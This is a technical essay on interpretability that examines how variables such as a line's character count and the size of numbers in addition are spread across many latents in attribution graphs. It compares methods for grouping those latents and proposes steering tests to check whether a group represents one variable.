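In Gurnee and colleagues' graph for this prompt, latents for the lengths of single tokens feed latents for the character count. Two count latents are active on "called", one for 35 to 55 characters and one for 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, since the true count of 42 is slightly below the second. Other latents are active on newline tokens and respond to the width of the line that has just ended, covering the possible widths with similar overlapping ranges.

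Count and width together activate boundary latents, which respond when the line is nearly full. These latents appear about a third of the way through the model and do not depend on the length of the next word. Much later in the model, a latent called a break predictor combines a boundary latent with one that promotes "aluminum". It is active only when the next word is too long for the space left, and it makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. It has more influence than any other latent in the graph. The model also has break suppressors, which are active when the next word only just fits.

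A plain attribution graph leaves out the most interesting step, the comparison between the count at the current token and the width stored at the previous newline. An attention head on the current token makes this comparison and expresses the result as the strength of its attention to the newline. Because the graph holds attention fixed, it shows only that information moved from the newline to the boundary latents. Ameisen and colleagues had the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. Their graph traced the answer "B" to a latent for tokens that follow "(b)" on a correct answer, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

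Gurnee and colleagues filled this gap by splitting the attention score into pairs of latents. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation at the current token, $\mathbf{y}$ the activation at the newline, and $W$ the product of the head's query and key matrices, the score is approximately

$$\mathbf{x}^\top W\,\mathbf{y} \approx \sum_i \sum_j f_i(\mathbf{x})\,f_j(\mathbf{y})\;\mathbf{d}_i^\top W\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

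apart from constants and reconstruction error. The top latent on the current token's side was one for counts of 35 to 50, and the top latent on the newline's side was one for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters. Several count latents were often active at once with different strengths, which made the researchers suspect that the latents were dividing up a manifold.

### The same circuit as geometry

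Line width also has a curve, similar to the count's. The researchers trained one probe for each width and one for each count, then compared their directions. In the residual stream, each count's probe is closest to the probe for the equal width, but the cosine similarity is never above about 0.25. After a boundary head's query and key matrices transform the probes, the similarity reaches almost 1 and each count matches a slightly larger width, so the head has in effect rotated one curve relative to the other. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

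A circle is a simplified version of this mechanism. Put the count $i$ at the angle $\omega i$ and the width $k$ at the angle $\omega k$, and let the head rotate the count by $\omega\delta$. The attention score is then proportional to

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - \delta)\big)$$

which is largest when exactly $\delta$ characters remain, whatever the width. This is why one head can detect the end of a 40-character line and of a 120-character line. A count stored along a straight line wouldn't allow this, because a linear map can only rescale it. The score would then be proportional to $i \times k$, which keeps growing along the line and has no peak near the end. The real curves aren't circles, but they are fairly close to a combination of waves. Waves explain at most 10% less of the variation than the same number of principal components, which are the best possible choice.

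A single boundary head isn't enough to tell how many characters remain. One head's output is about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, as one would expect from a score that rises to a peak and then falls. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads with different offsets. In one set, the first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's when 10 to 20 remain, and the third's when 5 to 15 remain. Their outputs add up to an evenly spaced curve, and two dimensions hold 92% of its variation. A single head's output is nearly straight and can't form a curve, so after finding one boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there were others.

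Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in almost orthogonal subspaces. The model can therefore add the two vectors without mixing them up, and a plane then separates cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't. On real text, this plane predicted newlines with an AUC of 0.91, which means that a randomly chosen position before a newline scored higher than a randomly chosen position elsewhere 91% of the time. The errors come partly from using only three dimensions and partly from the model's incorrect next-word predictions.

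Attention heads also build the character count. Five heads in the first layer each add a nearly straight piece, and the sum is a curve that predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. With 11 heads from the first two layers, the $R^2$ rises to 0.97. Each head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This gives a rough number of tokens, which the head converts to characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually short or long tokens.

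### What the interventions establish

To test whether the model uses the count curve, Gurnee and colleagues set the activations in the curve's subspace to zero at one early layer. The model's loss rose sharply when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size had much less effect, but this is a weak comparison because the random subspace probably held much less of the variation in the activations. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is better evidence, because it shows that the curve's subspace matters specifically for predicting newlines.

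They also changed the count without changing the text. On the aluminum prompt, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count $c$:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_c$$

They did this at three neighboring early layers and on the last two tokens, keeping the second-to-last token's count six characters lower so that the two counts were consistent. The prediction changed with the substituted count, even when they changed only the six dimensions of the curve. The same two experiments on the two-dimensional curve for characters remaining gave similar results.

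These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the count in this subspace to predict newlines. However, the substitutions come from a single prompt, and none of the experiments favors a description in terms of geometry over one in terms of latents. Ten latents reconstruct the curve, so moving along it also changes which latents are active, and both descriptions predict the same outcome.

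The evidence for the attention step comes from the weights and from a test with distracting text. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in listings of code changes, where a new count may have to start. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the newline prediction failed. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly related to code, and strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to lower the probability more. A graph with frozen attention couldn't have predicted these effects.

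### Counting the cost of the pieces

The numbers in this part are illustrative, not measured. They are based on ten triangular count latents with peaks 15 characters apart, taken from the worked example of a group label, and on the assumption that ten latents tile the line width in the same way.

Ten count latents and ten width latents make 100 pairs, each with its own term in a boundary head's attention score. A line can't be longer than its width allows, so only 64 of the pairs can occur. About two latents of each kind are active at a time, so one prompt involves about four pairs, and seeing all 64 would take at least 16 prompts. The head attends when the width is slightly larger than the count. In a ten-by-ten table of the pairs, this rule is a diagonal stripe, and each prompt shows a two-by-two block of the table.

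| | In latents | As geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Parts that represent count and width | 20 latents | 2 curves |
| What one boundary head does | 100 pair terms | 1 rotation |
| What three boundary heads do | 300 pair terms | 3 rotations |
| Pair terms active on one prompt, three heads | about 12 | none |

A line that is 40 characters long so far and one that is 100 can both have 8 characters remaining. At 40 characters the third and fourth count latents are active, and at 100 the seventh and eighth. The line widths are 48 and 108, so the two prompts share no width latents either. If each graph also has two boundary latents, one latent for the next word and one break predictor, and these are the same in both, the graphs share four of their twelve distinct nodes. The geometric description is identical for both prompts, but matching the graphs node by node would suggest two different circuits that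 feed the same decision. With these latents, any two counts at least 30 characters apart have no count nodes in common.

Ameisen and colleagues note that it is hard to study how well a mechanism generalizes across prompts when different members of a family of latents are active on each prompt. Using another dictionary could make this harder by shifting the range each latent covers, although the ranges for the count were stable across three dictionary sizes.

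The choice of transcoder also affects the number of nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, a graph can repeat the same information at successive layers. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a seven-step path consisted entirely of latents for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to latents in the first layer. With per-layer transcoders, a tiled variable could appear as several latents at each of several layers.

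### Does pruning remove a divided variable?

A variable might also disappear from the graph because each of its pieces has little influence. A variable with 12% of the total influence would rank near the top as a single node. If it is split equally among four nodes, each has only 3%, and a rule that deletes every node below 5% would remove all four.

The pruning rules in use set a threshold for cumulative influence and have no fixed cutoff for a single node. A 5% cutoff would be far stricter than these rules, since no more than 20 nodes could pass it. In the acronym graph, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% adds 28 nodes that hold about 10% of the influence between them, or 0.36% each on average. Raising it again to 90% adds 82 nodes with an average of 0.12%. The default threshold's effective cutoff for a single node is therefore between those two averages, and a variable divided into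 four nodes with 3% each would survive easily. The variable would have to be split evenly over more than 30 nodes before pruning could remove it completely.

So the danger in the example arises mainly after pruning, when a person decides which nodes to read. A graph with 55 nodes is already too large for a diagram, and some have several hundred. Ameisen and colleagues selected by hand the parts shown in their published diagrams, and they deliberately don't measure how much of the model's behavior those parts explain. Someone who looks only at nodes above 5% would miss the divided variable but keep a less important one that has a single latent. Adding up the influence of related nodes before choosing would prevent this.

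Long prompts carry a further risk because the open-source tool includes at most 7,500 latents by default. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 235 active latents per token on average, and at that rate a 32-token prompt would already reach the limit. Line-breaking prompts need several lines of text before the model can infer the width.

Splitting can also make a variable look more important than it is, because the ranking ignores signs. If one count latent pushes a target up by 5 and its neighbor pushes it down by 4, their combined effect is 1, but their effects add up to 9 in the ranking. This could easily happen when the target is a boundary latent, which should respond to some counts but not to others close by.

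### The case for the complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues argue that both descriptions of the circuit are true. The table of latent pairs and the rotation describe the same attention head, just as the ten activation values and the position on the curve describe the same count. The complexity tax comes from stopping at the table or the activation values, which have more parts.

The researchers still needed the latents to find the geometry. Their first attempt, without latents, failed because they didn't know to distinguish line width from character count, didn't expect the model to represent the width only on newline tokens, and began with probes designed for a straight line. From the latents, they learned which variables the model represents and where, and could then construct the curves directly.

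Geometric analysis also applies to fewer cases, since it requires a variable whose values someone can list, and it takes a lot of a researcher's time. For steps that depend on meaning, such as choosing the word "aluminum", Gurnee and colleagues relied on latents alone. Even for the final decision, they think the separating plane is only a partial explanation, because it doesn't cover words of several tokens.

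The argument is convincing for this circuit, but the geometric description also takes work to produce. The researchers needed average activations for 150 counts to draw the curve, and probes for every width to see the rotation. That work is worthwhile here because the same curve and rotation cover every combination of count and width. For a variable that a circuit uses at only a few values, a short list of latents could well be simpler.

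Some of the complexity comes from the network itself rather than the dictionary. The five counting heads and three boundary heads would remain separate even if the dictionary kept the character count in one piece. The boundary heads also do some tiling of their own, since each responds most strongly at a different distance from the end of the line.

### Adding two numbers

Addition is a useful second case because three teams have described how language models add, each using different units. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They recorded each latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they know exactly what each latent responds to in this task.

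Some latents track approximate size. They respond to a first number near 30, a second number near 59, and a sum near 92. Others track the last digit and respond to a number that ends in 6, a number that ends in 9, and a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers reversed the latents for the final 6, the path for last digits weakened, the path for size stayed mostly intact, and the model output 98 with high confidence. Reversing the latents for the final 9 gave 91. Both answers keep the correct first digit, which fits the account of two paths, although the researchers warn against reading much into the particular last digits.

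Between the inputs and the sum, the graph has lookup latents, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. These follow from the way a latent works. Before its threshold, a latent adds up separate contributions from the two numbers, so its inputs $h$ satisfy

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If a latent is active on both $1+4$ and $2+3$, the left side is positive, so the latent must also be active on $1+3$ or $2+4$. No latent can therefore respond only to "the sum is 5" in a single step. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the model's own neurons have the same limitation, so the model must also use an intermediate step.

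The lookup latents were also easy to mislabel. The researchers first looked at ordinary text examples and thought the latent for 6 and 9 was for sums that end in 5. They corrected the label only after seeing a plot of all 10,000 sums.

An earlier account used neurons instead of latents. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) in the middle and late layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even. Each neuron adds a little support for the answers that fit its rule, and the correct answer gets the most support in total. They called this a "bag of heuristics".

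They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell by less. But they had defined the types of rule themselves after looking at plots, and they counted a neuron as a match if its activity overlapped with the rule by 60%. They acknowledge that these types may reflect what people find easy to recognize.

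A third account starts from the representation of numbers. Earlier work had modeled it as a circle in base 10 or as a line, with little causal evidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalized helix, which combines several circles with a straight line for magnitude. In a post of the same title, they report strong periodic components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, along with many slower ones. They propose that the models add by rotating these circles, as one adds hours on a clock. For a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ has the angle $2\pi a/T$, and the angle of the sum follows from

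$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a+b)}{T} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}\cos\frac{2\pi b}{T} - \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\sin\frac{2\pi b}{T}$$

and a matching formula for the sine. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 and corresponds to a last digit of 5. Circles with longer periods and the straight line give the approximate size.

### Which differences are real?

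The three accounts sound like rival theories, but much of the disagreement comes from the units. Consider a unit that is active when a wave centered on the number $m$ exceeds a threshold of 0.9:

$$\cos\frac{2\pi(a - m)}{T} > 0.9$$

With a period of 100, it is active on 15 consecutive numbers, so among the numbers from 0 to 99 it looks like a unit for a range. With a period of 10, it is active only on numbers with one particular last digit. So range units and last-digit units could both be pieces of a single helix. Ameisen and colleagues report that Kantamneni and Tegmark fit neurons as sums of waves with a threshold, and that some of the important latents in Haiku have similar plots. Ameisen and colleagues describe their own latents as high- and low-precision versions of the clock method.

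Nikankin and colleagues found range-tuned neurons in the network itself, so the division into ranges doesn't come only from training a sparse dictionary. Describing addition as a list of these neurons may still be more complicated than necessary, but the description would use the network's own units. The number of rules is a poor measure of the computation's complexity, because it depends on the thresholds and on how finely a researcher sorts the plots.

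Other differences would remain whatever units were used. Some important latents in Haiku respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, and a few waves can't describe these responses. Ameisen and colleagues connect this to the helix account's finding that keeping only the helix preserves much, but not all, of a model's performance on addition. Nikankin and colleagues also consider waves only part of the mechanism, based on evidence from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The helix therefore seems to describe most of the representation well but only part of the computation.

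The accounts also differ on whether the rules are ordered. In a bag of heuristics they are not, and each rule promotes answers independently. In Haiku, reversing the latents for a final 6 also weakened the lookup latents and the latents for the sum, so the rules form a sequence, which Ameisen and colleagues call a "graph of heuristics". Part of this result was expected, because an intervention with attention fixed nearly always confirms the direct edges. The effects two or more steps away are the real test of the graph, and they mostly agreed with it. Nikankin and colleagues distinguished neurons that promote answers from neurons that prepare information for later layers, so their findings are compatible with some order.

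Extending the plots from two-digit to three-digit numbers would also show whether the latents for approximate size are pieces of a circle or separate ranges, which plots that stop at 99 can't do. A unit that thresholds a wave with period 100 and is active around 36 should also be active around 136 and 236, unless the straight part of the helix suppresses it, while a true range unit should not.

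## Grouping graph nodes and testing the groups

When a graph spreads the character count over several nodes, merging them into a supernode makes the graph easier to read. People have mostly done this by hand, based on the passages that activate each latent, the output tokens it promotes and its place in the graph. According to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, this can take one to two hours per graph. The paper's 15 hand-annotated reference graphs have 6.6 supernodes on average, with about five latents in each.

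A supernode groups nodes that play a similar role on one prompt. This works better for a concept such as a city or a state than for a variable such as a character count. A person would merge two count latents into a supernode when the count is 50 and two different latents when it is 100. Neither graph would show that the two supernodes represent parts of the same quantity.

Three published methods build supernodes automatically, but no one seems to have tried any of them on latents with known tuning curves that tile a variable. The claims below about tiling are inferences from how the methods work, except those based on two experiments on addition.

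### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo (2026; first posted November 2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, replace the person's judgment with fixed rules. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", their pipeline keeps the latents that together account for 95% of the graph's influence. A language model picks out the main concepts and writes four or five short probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The pipeline then measures each latent at every token of every probe.

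A few statistics summarize each latent's responses, including how often it peaks on the same token and whether that token carries meaning or is only grammatical. Each latent is then assigned a role by the first rule whose thresholds its statistics meet.

| Role | Rule | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on one and the same token in at least 80% of probes | Texas |
| Say-X | Peaks on grammatical words such as "is", in layer 7 or later | Say (Austin) |
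| Relationship | Activity spread thinly over the whole probe | (capital) related |
| Concept | Most of the rest | Hopper |

Latents with the same role and name form a supernode. A latent's name is the content word on which it peaks most strongly or, for a say-X latent, the nearby content word it seems to promote. For the Dallas prompt, the pipeline grouped 458 of 1,182 latents into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83. A human annotation of the same prompt has 21 latents in five supernodes and a score of 0.70.

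Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping one entity for another. For example, they suppressed the supernodes for Colorado, amplified those for Michigan, and checked whether the answer changed from Denver to Lansing. They did this in Gemma 2 2B for four kinds of facts. One baseline used the same number of random latents from the same layers. Another used the latents with the most influence in the graph, up to the same total influence.

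| Facts | Swaps | Supernodes | Random latents | High-influence latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The results slightly favor supernodes. For each swap, Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes at several strengths and kept the best, while the baselines had a similar search over strengths only. The best fixed combination for state capitals, which changes only the state and the capital, succeeded on 43.6% of swaps at the default strength, still far above both baselines.

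A smaller comparison used the hand-annotated Dallas graph as the target. The automatic supernodes changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states, and the human ones did so for 38. With the labels on the human supernodes shuffled, none of the 49 swaps worked. Each swap amplified about four latents with the human supernodes and about 97 with the automatic ones.

All these facts have separate answers, so a tiled variable would be a new kind of input. On a prompt about 50 degrees, the active temperature latents would probably all peak on the number, and the rules would merge them into a supernode named "50". A prompt about 90 degrees would get a separate supernode named "90". The rules should work less well for the character count. A latent for 35 to 55 characters peaks on whatever word falls in that range, so its name would be a word unrelated to the count.

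The raw measurements could support a better grouping. If the probes were wrapped paragraphs and the pipeline recorded the character count at each token rather than recording the peak word, it would have every latent's tuning curve. Birardi and Paulo suggest a similar approach for future work, using probes that differ minimally from the original prompt along one dimension. But the pipeline only measures latents in the graph, so the latents for other counts would still be missing.

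### Clustering by attribution profile

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) groups nodes using a whole set of prompts. Its nodes are individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method would also work on latents. Each neuron gets an attribution profile for each prompt, with two lists of numbers. The input list gives how much of the neuron's activation comes from each prompt token. The output list gives the neuron's contribution to the score of each of the five most likely next tokens.

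To compare neurons $i$ and $j$ on prompt $c$, ADAG computes the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, and replaces negative values with zero. With $a_c$ and $b_c$ as the two results, the overall similarity is the average of their harmonic means:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\,a_c\,b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both neurons, and $S_{ij}$ is zero if this set is empty. The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. If the input similarity is 0.9 and the output similarity is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. Arora and colleagues chose the harmonic mean to avoid grouping neurons that have opposite effects on the output.

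The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as link strengths between neurons and divides the neurons where the links are weak. It finds the patterns that vary most smoothly across the linked neurons (the eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues), uses them as coordinates, and groups neurons that are close together. The researchers set the number of clusters by hand. Language models then describe what each cluster responds to and what it promotes.

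The ADAG paper tests its clustering on questions about state capitals, using 64 clusters. When plain k-means grouped the same profiles, 10.3% of the pairs within clusters had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with almost none for ADAG. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and around 0 for overlapping ones, rose from 0.02 to 0.19. This is a clear improvement, but many neurons are still close to the border of another cluster.

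Setting a cluster's activations to zero showed whether its label fit. On the Dallas question, the model normally gave Austin a probability of 96.5%. Removing the cluster labeled "capital city first token" made it answer Texas instead, with a probability of 93.4%. When the cluster labeled "Dallas Texas" was removed, Austin fell to 52.7% and Oklahoma rose to 22.1%. Removing most other clusters changed little.

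Arora and colleagues also used ADAG on a prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice in 28% of responses. After they switched off a cluster labeled "pills safety redirect", the rate rose to 88%, although 21% of the responses were then incoherent. So ADAG can find clusters with a strong and understandable effect on the output.

### A chain of neighbors

When latents tile a variable, most pairs of them are never active together. The simplified count latents from the earlier examples are ten triangles with peaks 15 characters apart. If we look only at the last token of each prompt, only the nine neighboring pairs are ever active together. ADAG would give the other 36 pairs a similarity of zero, the same value it gives to unrelated latents.

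The ten latents can then be grouped only as a chain, with each linked to its neighbors. Finding the whole chain requires prompts that stop at every stage of the line. If the prompts stop only at about 40 and about 100 characters, the method finds two unconnected pairs. If they stop at random points up to 150 characters, it takes about 28 prompts on average before all neighboring pairs have appeared.

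The output lists can break the chain too. Near the end of a line, a latent for a high count may push toward a newline while its neighbor for a lower count pushes against it. Their output similarity is then negative, so ADAG replaces it with zero, which makes the harmonic mean zero as well. ADAG does this to avoid mixing opposite effects, which makes sense if a supernode should have one role. But the latents for one variable have to affect the output differently for the model to use that variable to make a decision.

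The algorithm returns exactly as many clusters as the researchers ask for, so it may split even an unbroken chain. The coordinates from the previous step might still preserve the order of the latents, because on a simple chain one of the smooth patterns changes almost steadily from one end to the other. Anyone who uses ADAG on a possible variable should therefore plot these coordinates as well as read the final clusters.

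The addition experiment gives some direct evidence. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and set the number of clusters to 256. In the circuit for 18 + 24, eleven clusters have labels such as "sums near 42", "sums near 60" and "sums near 88", or the negation of such a label. The prompts covered every possible sum, so missing values can't explain why these clusters stayed separate. More likely, they stayed separate because their neurons promote different answers and because 256 clusters allow fine divisions.

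The "sums near 42" cluster is mainly active when the sum is around 40 or 140. We would expect this pattern from neurons that follow a wave with a period of 100, as in the helix account of addition. But the plot shows only the cluster as a whole, so the cluster could also mix neurons for two separate ranges.

Removing or doubling any one cluster never changed the model's top answer. Without "sums near 42", the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8%. Without "sums near 185", which should hardly matter for this problem, the probability was 92.2%. The labels may be inaccurate, or enough other clusters may support the same answer. Either way, these range clusters are a poor guide to the effect of intervening on one of them. Arora and colleagues report no experiment that changes all the range clusters together, which would better test whether they represent a single quantity.

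### Grouping by description

The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) is simpler because it groups latents by their descriptions alone. It uses Gemma 2 2B with single-layer transcoders. GPT-5 mini describes each latent from five activating passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then forms supernodes from the 50 most influential latents, assigns the remaining latents in batches of 50, and finally renames, merges or drops supernodes. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with 585 latents.

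The researchers scored the supernodes in two ways. In feature detection, a language model reads a supernode's description and, from the descriptions of ten latents, picks the one latent that belongs to the supernode. In text detection, it picks the five passages out of ten that activate members of the supernode.

| Supernodes | Latents grouped per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
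| Made by people | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 latents | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all latents | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The automatic groups' advantage in feature detection probably overstates their quality, because the pipeline sorts latents by their descriptions and the test then checks whether those descriptions match. People could also use the structure of the graph, which this test doesn't reward. The wrong options come from ungrouped latents, and when people group only 34 latents in a large graph, some of the rest may fit the supernode just as well. In text detection, which uses actual text as evidence, the automatic and human groups score about the same.

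For 97 of 100 questions about the capital of the state or country that contains a given place, the pipeline produced a supernode for that state or country, which the prompt never names. Suppressing this supernode made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying it made the answer more likely.

It did badly on about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 supernodes in these graphs had a name that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the other names referred to visible tokens, such as a particular digit, or to numbers in general. Yet on a sample of 20 graphs, the scores were 87% for feature detection and 70% for text detection. The researchers conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals meaningful structure. Scores for single labels have the same weakness.

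Whether a language model groups the latents that tile a variable would depend on their descriptions. It could easily group two latents described as "35 to 55 characters into a line" and "45 to 65 characters into a line". It might not group "cold weather" with "extreme heat", and its instructions are to "prefer two narrow groups over one vague bucket". The two temperature latents would also rarely be in the same graph.

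The instructions also tell the model to leave grammatical tokens, punctuation and typographic patterns ungrouped, since these are usually uninteresting. Character-count latents with vague descriptions about newlines could well fall under that rule, and the summary would then omit the circuit's main variable. The pipeline ignores the position at which each latent is active, although in the line-breaking circuit position separates the latents for the current count from those for the width of the previous line.

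The instructions could easily include a question about whether any descriptions give different values of the same quantity, as well as each latent's tuning curve where one exists. The researchers think better description and grouping steps might recover the structure of addition.

### Latents that exclude each other

Bhalla and colleagues use Ising couplings to group latents by mutual exclusion. Their method also treats a strongly negative coupling as a link, so it can use the pairs that ADAG can't compare. All 45 pairs of count latents can then contribute evidence, instead of only nine.

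However, many things exclude each other without lying on a scale. For example, latents for Texas and Iowa would also have a negative coupling in questions about one state at a time. Exclusion can suggest that latents are alternatives, but researchers need the overlap between neighbors to order them and a sweep through known values to confirm that order.

Couplings also come from ordinary text and don't require a graph, so one could find the groups in the dictionary first, then trace circuits and mark each node with its variable. A graph at 40 characters and one at 100 would contain different latents with the same mark. Nodes with opposite effects could share a mark but stay separate in the diagram, so no one would have to choose between grouping by role and grouping by variable. This is only a proposal, since Bhalla and colleagues didn't apply their groups to attribution graphs, and it depends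 on finding the right groups.

### Moving a variable and moving one latent

If a group represents a variable, changing the group should change the variable. The usual way to steer a model is to add a fixed vector to its activations. On a curve, the right vector depends on the starting point. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which is about models that generate images from text, gives a general formula. Let $e(\mathbf{x})$ be the position of an activation along the curve and $\gamma(z)$ the point on the curve at position $z$. To move by $\alpha$, one computes

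$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \gamma\big(e(\mathbf{x}) + \alpha\big) - \gamma\big(e(\mathbf{x})\big).$$

If the curve is a straight line with direction $\mathbf{w}$, the change is always $\alpha\mathbf{w}$, which is ordinary steering.

A circle of radius 1 shows the difference. If the activation moves in a straight line between two points 90 degrees apart, its length falls to 0.71 at the halfway point, so it has left the circle. If the points are 180 degrees apart, the halfway point is the center, where nothing remains of the variable. Splitting the 90-degree move into four straight steps of 22.5 degrees keeps the length above 0.98 throughout.

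Raising a single latent is worse in this example. If its direction is 90 degrees from the current activation, its activation value has to rise to about 5.7 before the sum points within 10 degrees of the target, and the vector is then almost six times as long as the circle's radius. This happens because the old value is still present. Removing it requires lowering the latents for the old value while raising those for the new one.

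Bhalla and colleagues steered along curves of this kind in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each variable, they found the principal components that capture 90% of the variation in the activations. They divided the variable's range into five to ten equal parts, averaged the activations in each part, and placed five to ten points on the line between each average and the next. Then they shifted the activation of one prompt near the middle of the range by the difference between each of these points and the overall average.

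For temperature, they had the model complete a sentence about the weather that ended in "which is" and tracked the probabilities of seven words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected way, as did those for color names and other variables. But the experiment used one starting prompt per variable and didn't compare the curve with a straight line, a random direction or a single latent.

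*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares steering along straight lines and curves, using activations that vary with the mean of a distribution of numbers, from 300 to 700. Steering in a straight line between two average activations pushed the model's predictions far from the kind of distribution it should produce. Steering along a smooth curve through the averages kept them much closer.

A related study, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), tests the connection between activations and outputs in both directions. In one direction, it moves activations along their curve and measures whether the output probabilities follow a curve of their own. In the other, it searches for activations that produce the desired outputs and checks whether they lie on the original curve. This reverse search is useful because it doesn't assume the curve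 is the best route.

None of this requires a dictionary, so it tests the curve and not a group of latents. To test the group, one can use the tuning curves from its label. Moving the variable from $v$ to $v'$ then means changing every latent in the group $G$ at once:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i \in G}\big(\tau_i(v') - \tau_i(v)\big)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In the simplified example, the third and fourth latents are active at a count of 50, and the sixth and seventh at 95. Moving the count from 50 to 95 turns the first pair off and the second pair on. Raising only the seventh latent leaves the third and fourth active, so the activation contains evidence for both counts.

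There is little direct evidence on steering single tiles. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with one latent often fails because it pushes activations off the curve, but they offer this as an explanation of earlier results and don't test it. Those results are also disputed. The benchmark paper *AxBench* (2025) concluded that even simple baselines steer better than SAEs, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform such baselines. Both papers are about steering in general, and a latent for a topic could steer well even if one tile of a temperature scale does not.

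Birardi and Paulo's experiments also show that the number of latents isn't decisive, because a few can be enough if they are the right ones. In the Dallas comparison, about four hand-picked latents worked almost as well as 97 chosen automatically. But when they tried to make the model name Mark Zuckerberg as the founder of various companies, amplifying the one, three, five or ten most influential latents never worked, and only the full set of 67 did.

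### Tests for a group

Before treating a set of nodes as one variable, a researcher should run at least four tests. The example is the aluminum prompt, which has 42 characters so far.

| Test | What should happen if the group represents the character count |
|---|---|
| Repeat the grouping on prompts with other counts | The same latents belong together, in the same order |
| Move the whole group from 42 down to 20 in small steps | The newline gradually becomes less likely and "aluminum" more likely |
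| Change only the latent that peaks nearest to 20 | The output shifts less, or becomes erratic |
| Change a matched random group | The output doesn't follow the intended count |

The repeat should use two sets of prompts that each cover the whole range. Graphs at 40 and 100 characters share no count latents, so comparing their supernodes directly would fail even a correct group. Instead, one can group the nodes from each set separately and measure how well the two groupings agree. A harder version forms the group from short lines and uses its label to predict which latents will be active on longer ones. Probe prompting and grouping by description would probably fail even the easier version, because they build supernodes for one graph at a time.

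Before moving the group, the researcher should write down the expected direction. They should track probabilities and not only the top answer, which can switch suddenly even when the probabilities change smoothly. The model's attention should also be free to change, as in Birardi and Paulo's swaps. The line-breaking circuit uses attention to compare the count with the width, so freezing attention could hide most of the effect. Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test on the count curve by substituting average activations, but this doesn't test the ten latents as a group.

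The comparison with one latent is fair only if both interventions are tuned to their best strength. Birardi and Paulo used a default amplification of 20, but most of the extra successes from their search over strengths came near 2.4 or 6.9. Some swaps produced nonsense at 20 but not at a lower strength. The single latent should also be tested on both small and large moves. It may work for a small move to a neighboring value and fail for a large one, which would support the idea that it is a tile.

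A matched random group needs the same number of latents in each layer as the group being tested and a similar overall size of change. Changing it will usually have some effect. In three of Birardi and Paulo's four domains, random latents suppressed the original answer more strongly than the supernodes did, but they seldom produced the intended new answer. A drop in the original answer is therefore weak evidence for a group, and a shift toward the value the researcher chose is stronger evidence.

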